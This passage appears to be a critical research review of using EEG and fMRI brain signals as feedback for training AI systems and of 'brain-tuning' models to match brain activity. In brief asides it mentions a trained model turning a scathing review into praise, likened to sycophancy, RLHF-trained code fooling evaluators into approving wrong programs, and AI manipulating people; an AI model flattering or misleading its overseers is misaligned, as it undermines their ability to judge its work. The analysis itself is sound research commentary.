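Harada and Oseki's method, Cognitive Preference Optimization, is the closest of the four to ordinary preference training. It uses recordings of 12 people who read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers paired the sentences and always treated the positive one as preferred. Their decoder, based on an 8-billion-parameter language model, received each word with the EEG recorded while a person looked at it, and learned to score the preferred sentence higher.

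Adding EEG raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the EEG with random numbers, accuracy fell to 75.4%, so the gain didn't come merely from giving the decoder more inputs. A second version of the language model showed the same pattern, with a gain of 2.5 points.

Further comparisons would help to identify the source of the gain. A decoder that receives only EEG would show how much information the recordings contain without the text. A decoder that receives real EEG from the wrong sentence would be a better control than random numbers, which differ from EEG in many ways. Eye movements may also have contributed, because the length of each EEG segment depended on how long the reader looked at the word. A version with gaze data alone could test this.

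The researchers then used the decoder's choices to train a small language model, GPT-2 Large, with DPO. The trained model wrote more positive reviews than the original. It did about as well as models trained on human ratings or on the text-only decoder's choices, and perhaps slightly better. All three kinds of feedback covered the same 506 pairs.

The EEG feedback took more effort to collect than the human feedback, even for the same number of pairs. The human feedback came from ratings of 47 sentences, because each rated sentence can appear in many pairs. Rating that many sentences on a five-point scale takes a few minutes. The EEG decoder needed hours of recordings as well as human labels. The researchers divided the 400 sentences into ten parts and trained the decoder on nine to label the tenth, so people had already labelled about 360 sentences for every 40 that the decoder labelled.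 The method could save work if a decoder trained once could label a much larger set, but this experiment didn't test that.

A text classifier could also have supplied the entire training signal, without any EEG recordings. The researchers used one, along with GPT-4o, to check whether the trained model's reviews were positive, and the same kind of judgement could have been used to train the model.

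Positive sentiment is also a poor proxy for what people want. Given the opening of a scathing review, the trained model sometimes began praising the film halfway through. The researchers were training for this, but an assistant that did the same with a user's business plan would be sycophantic. The readers had only judged what the sentences expressed, not whether they preferred positive reviews. The researchers decided that positive was better.

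### Satisfaction with generated images

Zhang and colleagues used labels that are much closer to preferences. Ten participants each saw 130 images with the prompts that had produced them, and rated each image as satisfactory or not. They rated each image again immediately afterwards, and the researchers dropped any image whose two ratings differed. The best decoder, a model pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was correct about 81% of the time. A much simpler statistical method reached 78%.

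To rule out that the decoder was detecting finger movement, the researchers used only EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press. Electrodes over the brain's movement areas contributed least, while removing those at the front of the head lowered accuracy to 76%.

Dropping inconsistent ratings makes sense for training, but it also makes the test easier. The 81% figure excludes the images people waver on, where a second source of evidence would be most useful. There is also no comparison with a decoder that sees the prompt and the image but no EEG. Many of the prompts asked for things a program can check, such as seven ice cubes and three coins, so this comparison is needed to tell whether the EEG adds anything to an AI judge. Harada and Oseki's text-only baseline provided such a comparison for film reviews.

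Whenever the decoder classified the user as dissatisfied with an image, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator generated a new image, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that users called satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. Results also improved with six other generators.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the EEG, because the study did not test whether rewriting the prompt every time, or at random, would also have helped. A rough calculation shows how much the loop could help even if rewriting the prompt made no difference. If every new image had a 65% chance of satisfying the user and the decoder was right 80% of the time, the user would be satisfied in about 88% of cases after up to five retries. With a button that always registered the user's verdict correctly, this would rise to more than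 99%. These figures are too optimistic for difficult prompts, on which a generator may fail every time, but they suggest that a decoder can be useful in such a loop and that a button would be better.

Zhang and colleagues intend the interface for people who can't press a button because of conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and who may have clear preferences but be unable to speak or type. For these users, the right comparison is with other ways to answer yes or no, such as eye tracking. However, the participants in this study were healthy, and the researchers used the timing of their button presses to find the relevant two seconds of EEG. A system for someone who can't press a button would need another way to find that segment.

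### Blood oxygen and value estimates

In the Tufts dataset, participants watched or controlled an agent in one of three tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between flags, or flying a bird between pipes in the game Flappy Bird. The agents they watched started out competent and later began to fail on purpose. The researchers based every label on what the agent did. For the most fine-grained labels, they compared each action with those of ten near-optimal policies.

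Such labels are objective and easy to produce, but they don't record participants' judgements. A participant might admire a risky landing or miss a small mistake, and the label would be the same. Some participants said watching the agents was boring, so they may not have been evaluating the agents at all.

Decoders trained and tested on the same group of people distinguished good behaviour from bad with an average F1 score of 0.67. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses, and guessing would give 0.50. For people whose data was not used in training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 across the six conditions, about the level of guessing. Calibrating the decoder with a fifth of a new person's data raised the average only from 0.49 to 0.55.

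The gap in performance between familiar and new people may have a technical cause. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of five to seven seconds, starting a new one every second or two, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test sets, a decoder could do well by recognising the moment instead of the person's reaction. The researchers don't say whether their split prevented this. For finer predictions of how far an action was from the ideal, the decoders explained around 80% of the variation in familiar people and almost none in new ones. Such an overlap would produce this pattern, but real differences between people's brains could too.

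In the 2026 study, the group used the decoders to train a simulated robot arm. Their framework, NEURO-LOOP, can add the brain signal at three points in the learning process. It can change the reward for an action, the priority with which the algorithm revisits an experience, or the value estimate, which is the total future reward the algorithm expects after an action. In each case, the new number is

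(old number + confidence × typical number for the decoded class) × β

Suppose β = 1, the current value estimate for a movement is 4, and typical values are 10 for good movements and 2 for bad ones. If the decoder classifies the movement as good with 70% confidence, the estimate becomes 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11. If it classifies the movement as bad with the same confidence, the estimate becomes 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.4.

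Changing the value estimates clearly improved learning, changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the reward made almost no difference. Santaniello and colleagues think this is because value estimates influence the policy most directly. The brain data helped only early in training, before the arm succeeded in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

The study's baseline is a good one because it used the same recorded robot movements without the brain signal. When the researchers flipped a growing share of the decoder's outputs, the advantage over the baseline shrank, so the outputs must have contained useful information. But that information was about labels that a near-optimal policy had supplied. Anyone with such a policy could give its labels to the robot directly, without the decoder's mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may not match what participants thought,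 and they leave the comparison with other kinds of human feedback to future work.

Kim and colleagues' robot arm did benefit from a brain signal in its reward, perhaps because the baselines differed. Their arm learned almost nothing without the signal, so nearly any guidance would have helped. The Tufts arm could learn the task without help. Its algorithm also learns from failed attempts, by treating wherever the block ended up as the goal.

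### The same effort spent on ratings

None of the four lines of work compares brain signals with ratings that took the same time and money to collect. As a rough estimate from Zhang and colleagues' numbers, if people are satisfied with half of the images, a decoded label that matches the rating 81% of the time carries about 0.29 of the rating's 1 bit, so it takes more than three decoded labels to replace one clicked rating. Since annotators spend most of their time looking at the image, leaving out the click saves very little time, far less than it takes to fit a 64-channel EEG cap.

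Implicit feedback is more worthwhile when people would have read the answers anyway. Many chatbot users never rate anything, so even a weak signal from them would be new information. Their response and reading times are already available, but recording their brain signals would require them to wear a headset. The case for implicit feedback is therefore strongest where people are unwilling or unable to give ratings, and weakest for paid annotators, who can be asked directly.

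A fair test would give two groups of annotators the same number of paid hours, including setup and calibration. One group would rate answers with a mouse, and the other would read answers while wearing a headset. Researchers would train one reward model on each group's data and a third on ratings from an AI judge that sees only the text, then test all three against careful judgements from other people.

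Even if the headset clearly did better in one of these tasks, that would be little evidence that it helps with the judgements that are hardest to get right in alignment. A reader can tell within seconds that a review is positive, a user can count the ice cubes in a picture, and anyone can see a robot drop a block. The person has all the information they need for these judgements, and often a program could make them too. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved almost half of the wrong programs written after RLHF. An error-related potential occurs only if the person notices the error, so most of the wrong programs they approved would probably have produced none.

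The pupil evidence suggests that people register swapped choices without being aware of them. Researchers could test whether this also happens with other errors by recording programmers while they review code with planted bugs. A decoder would have to pick out the bugs that the programmers miss better than their own stated confidence does.

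## Training models to match brain activity

Brain-tuning also trains a model on brain recordings, but doesn't need a decoder to interpret them. It fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity predicts the recorded brain activity. For alignment, the hope is that a model that processes a situation more as people do will also judge it more as they do.

### How brain-tuning works

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) named the method brain-tuning in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a radio show.

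1. A person listens to a story in the scanner, which takes an image of the brain about every two seconds. Each image contains a reading for every voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.
2. The researchers keep the voxels that respond consistently when the person hears the same story again, and use those in areas for hearing and language.
3. A speech model processes the same audio. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond to a sound, so the researchers pair each image with the audio that came before it.
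4. An extra linear layer averages the model's output vectors and predicts the reading of each voxel.
5. Training adjusts both the extra layer and the model itself to make the predictions more accurate.

The loss is the squared error, added up over the voxels:

‖ŷ − y‖² = sum of (predicted reading − recorded reading)²

If the recorded activity in two voxels is 0.9 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is the sum of the squared errors, 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. If training moves the predictions to 0.7 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.05. Adjusting only the extra layer would show what the model already has in common with the brain. Brain-tuning also changes the model itself, so its internal activity comes to contain more of the information in the recording.

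The researchers measure the result, called brain alignment, by fitting a new linear layer to the finished model and correlating its predictions with each voxel's responses to a story left out of training. They divide the correlation by the voxel's noise ceiling, an estimate of how much of its signal any model could explain. A correlation of 0.2 in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.5 therefore counts as 0.4.

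A brain-tuned model has also had extra training on hours of stories, and the stories alone might improve it. Moussa and colleagues trained other versions of their models to check this.

| Version | What it learns from | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-tuned | The same audio, with the model's original training task | Exposure to the stories |
| Shuffled recordings | Brain recordings paired with the wrong audio | Training on any fMRI signal |
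| Speech-model teacher | Internal activity of a larger speech model | Copying a more capable speech model |
| Text-model teacher | Internal activity of GPT-2 or Llama 2 | Learning about meaning from a text model |

Brain-tuning raised alignment with language areas by 30% in two of three model families, while tuning with shuffled recordings or the larger speech model lowered it. Brain-tuned models also did better at recognising speech and at several related tasks. Stimulus-tuned models did about as well on these tasks as the original models, so exposure to the stories doesn't explain the gain. However, brain-tuning slightly improved emotion recognition in one family and made it slightly worse in the other two.

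Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned one model on three people's brain responses to about 16 hours of stories each. The model predicts each person's response in turn through the same output layer, which favours patterns that people share. Brain alignment rose by up to 50%. For people outside the tuning group, the model needed only about a fifth of the usual data to match the original model's best alignment. It also predicted the responses of 16 people in another dataset better than the original model did.

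*RABBiT* (2026) aims to predict a new person's responses with little or no data from them. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on fMRI better predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, so they are learning more than quirks of the scanner.

On two speech tasks, Moussa and Toneva's model improved with more brain data until it matched a model tuned on Llama 2's internal activity. A developer who wanted only that improvement could get it without brain recordings, which makes these results less impressive as a way to build better AI. Tuning on Llama 2 produced weaker brain alignment, so the recordings do contain something that Llama 2 doesn't supply, but there is no sign from these tasks that the difference is useful.

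### Six people watching *Friends*

In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) targeted the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain that helps people work out what others intend and feel. Six people had watched the sitcom *Friends* in a scanner. For each person, the researchers tuned a separate copy of a small audio-video model on the first three seasons, about 28 hours, and tested its alignment with brain activity on the fourth. Even with a lower reliability threshold than in the speech work, only 100 to 700 voxels remained per person.

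Alignment with brain activity rose in the target area and in one of two neighbouring areas. A copy trained on the same episodes without brain data showed no significant change. The brain-tuned models also became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even when the researchers left out every clip from *Friends*. But they were not significantly better at recognising sentiment or emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera.

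Someone who had learned to read people's feelings could probably do at least some of this on YouTube too. The models may instead have learned something about sitcoms, such as comic timing or audience laughter. The study also had no control with shuffled recordings, so it can't rule out that predicting any fMRI signal would have helped with sarcasm.

### Removing the match with the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead trained language models to predict brain activity badly. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, with brain recordings from people reading a Harry Potter chapter or radio stories.

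One output layer learns to predict the recordings, as in brain-tuning. A step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the training signal before it passes from this layer into the rest of the model. The layer therefore learns to find information about the brain's response, while the rest of the model learns to remove it. A second output layer keeps predicting words, which preserves the model's general ability to process language. The control model went through the same procedure with shuffled brain images.

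Merlin and Toneva compared models only where brain alignment had clearly fallen and word prediction had not significantly changed. They used more than 200 language datasets, with tasks such as recognising that "that grocery store" is correct and "that grocery stores" is not. The misaligned models did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance on Harry Potter and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where removing the alignment had worked less well. The main measure counts how often one model significantly outperforms the other, so it doesn't show how much worse the misaligned models did.

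Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment plays a critical role in language ability, but a more modest explanation also fits their results. A reader's brain activity depends on the meaning and grammar of the text, so a model can't discard everything that predicts this activity without losing some information about meaning and grammar. Discarding everything that predicts a text's French translation would probably do similar damage, but that wouldn't show that a model needs to resemble French.

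Models tuned to match the brain recordings beat the control models in every setting, but the original models beat them in some. Ordinary pretraining may therefore provide most of the alignment that these tasks require. None of the tasks tested whether a model behaved safely or shared people's values.

### The test on moral judgements

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing brain-tuning for alignment. The team used fMRI data from a 2013 study in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each from 1 to 4. They fine-tuned four language models on these recordings, on everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, or on both. If the recordings helped, models trained on both should answer the ETHICS questions better than models trained on ETHICS alone.

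The table gives average accuracy on the standard test questions. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, measured before any fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on both kinds of data.

| Model | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI | Brain score before | Brain score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | not given | not given |
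| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The recordings did not consistently improve accuracy. Two models did slightly better with them and two did worse, but accuracy varied so much between training runs that these differences mean little. For RoBERTa trained on both, the reported accuracy interval is 53% to 91%.

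Fine-tuning on the recordings didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of brain activity. The models also predicted activity in regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which served as a control. The experiment therefore never produced a model that processed moral scenarios in a more human way, so it can't show whether such a model would make better moral judgements. In the speech and *Friends* studies, alignment with brain activity did rise, so the researchers could test whether this helped.

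### Too little data or the wrong target

Karpov and colleagues call for more data on moral reasoning, and the speech results suggest that this would help. In Moussa and Toneva's experiments, tuning on several people had an advantage for new listeners only with more than about six hours of stories. The moral recordings also yielded few training examples, since the team took only one or a few time points from each scenario. The choice of brain regions may also have hurt the results. The speech researchers selected reliable voxels in relevant areas, whereas the moral models were trained to predict activity in 1,024 regions across the brain, many of them probably unrelated or only weakly related to the judgement.

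More data could fix this, but the model would still be trained on the wrong target. Someone who reads about a poisoning has to understand the words, imagine the scene and work out whether the poisoner knew what was in the cup. The 2013 study mainly examined this last step, in which the brain represents whether harm was intentional. A model that matched such activity perfectly might distinguish murder from an accident well, but that ability wouldn't lead it to avoid murder.

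Donoso proposes training on valuation signals, which would be a more direct target than activity that represents what happened. Asterisk's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes a related distinction. It divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and describes the first two as substantially mastered. If that is right, learning what signals train the brain may be more useful than copying the resulting representations. *Brain2Model Learning* uses brain activity from human decision-making to train models, but only in small demonstrations with a memory task and driving scenes.

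### Shared representations and shared values

The best evidence that human-like representations help models learn human values comes from an experiment without brain recordings. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked people how moral 50 actions were and how similar the actions were to one another. Simple learning agents then chose among some of these actions and received the human moral ratings as their reward. Each agent estimated the rating of an untried action using a language model's judgements of how similar that action was to the others.

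Agents with more human-like similarity judgements earned higher rewards, chose fewer immoral actions while learning, and did better on actions they had never tried. The pattern also held for most of the other values tested, including honesty and fairness. But Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful, "although not sufficient", and their method makes it easy to see why. With a single rated action, an agent's prediction for a new one is

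predicted rating = similarity × known rating

Suppose stealing sweets has a rating of −2, and people judge stealing medicine to be very similar, at 0.8. An agent that uses the same similarity predicts −1.6 for stealing medicine and avoids it. An agent that puts the similarity at 0.1 predicts only −0.2 and may try it. If the ratings are reversed, so that stealing sweets earns +2, the first agent predicts +1.6 for stealing medicine and starts stealing it sooner than the second. Its human-like representation helps it generalise from the ratings, whether they are good or bad.

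Policzer and colleagues warn that better social cognition could make AI systems better at manipulating people, as well as at communicating with them. A successful human con artist similarly understands very well what other people want and fear.

If brain alignment and human values went together, training a model to be helpful might also make it more brain-like, but the evidence conflicts. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) found that training models to follow instructions raised brain alignment by 6.2% on average, but didn't make their behaviour on a reading task more human. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 models and also found a gain from alignment training. But *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models' alignment* (Gao, Ma and colleagues)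 found that brain alignment increased with model size and not with instruction tuning.

Even a clear gain from training on brain activity could come from better comprehension rather than better values. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), the layers that best predict brain activity are close to the layer whose activity varies in the most independent ways. In one 32-layer language model, this variation peaks at layer 13, and layer 14 best matches fMRI data. Brain alignment therefore seems to measure how richly a model represents a text more than what the model does with it.

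Brain-tuning might still be a worthwhile way to help models learn more from human ratings. If a model generalised from ratings as people do, it might need fewer of them and draw fewer strange conclusions. It might also be harder to fool. Karpov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which tuning a vision model on recordings from macaque monkeys made it more robust to images altered to deceive it.

An experiment could test whether brain-tuning gives a model anything beyond a better representation. Researchers would record people's brain activity for many hours while they judged moral scenarios, tune a model on the recordings, and check that alignment rose for new people and new scenarios. They would compare this model with one tuned on shuffled recordings and one tuned on the ratings that the same people gave in the scanner. The second comparison is especially important. The moral-judgement project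 aimed to show that fMRI adds something beyond such ratings, according to the post *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, but its published comparison used ETHICS labels instead.

Each model would then learn from a small set of new human ratings, and a copy of it would learn from the same ratings reversed. If brain-tuning gives a model only human-like representations, the brain-tuned model should learn both sets faster than the controls. If it also gives the model something like human preferences, the model should learn the true ratings faster and the reversed ones more slowly.
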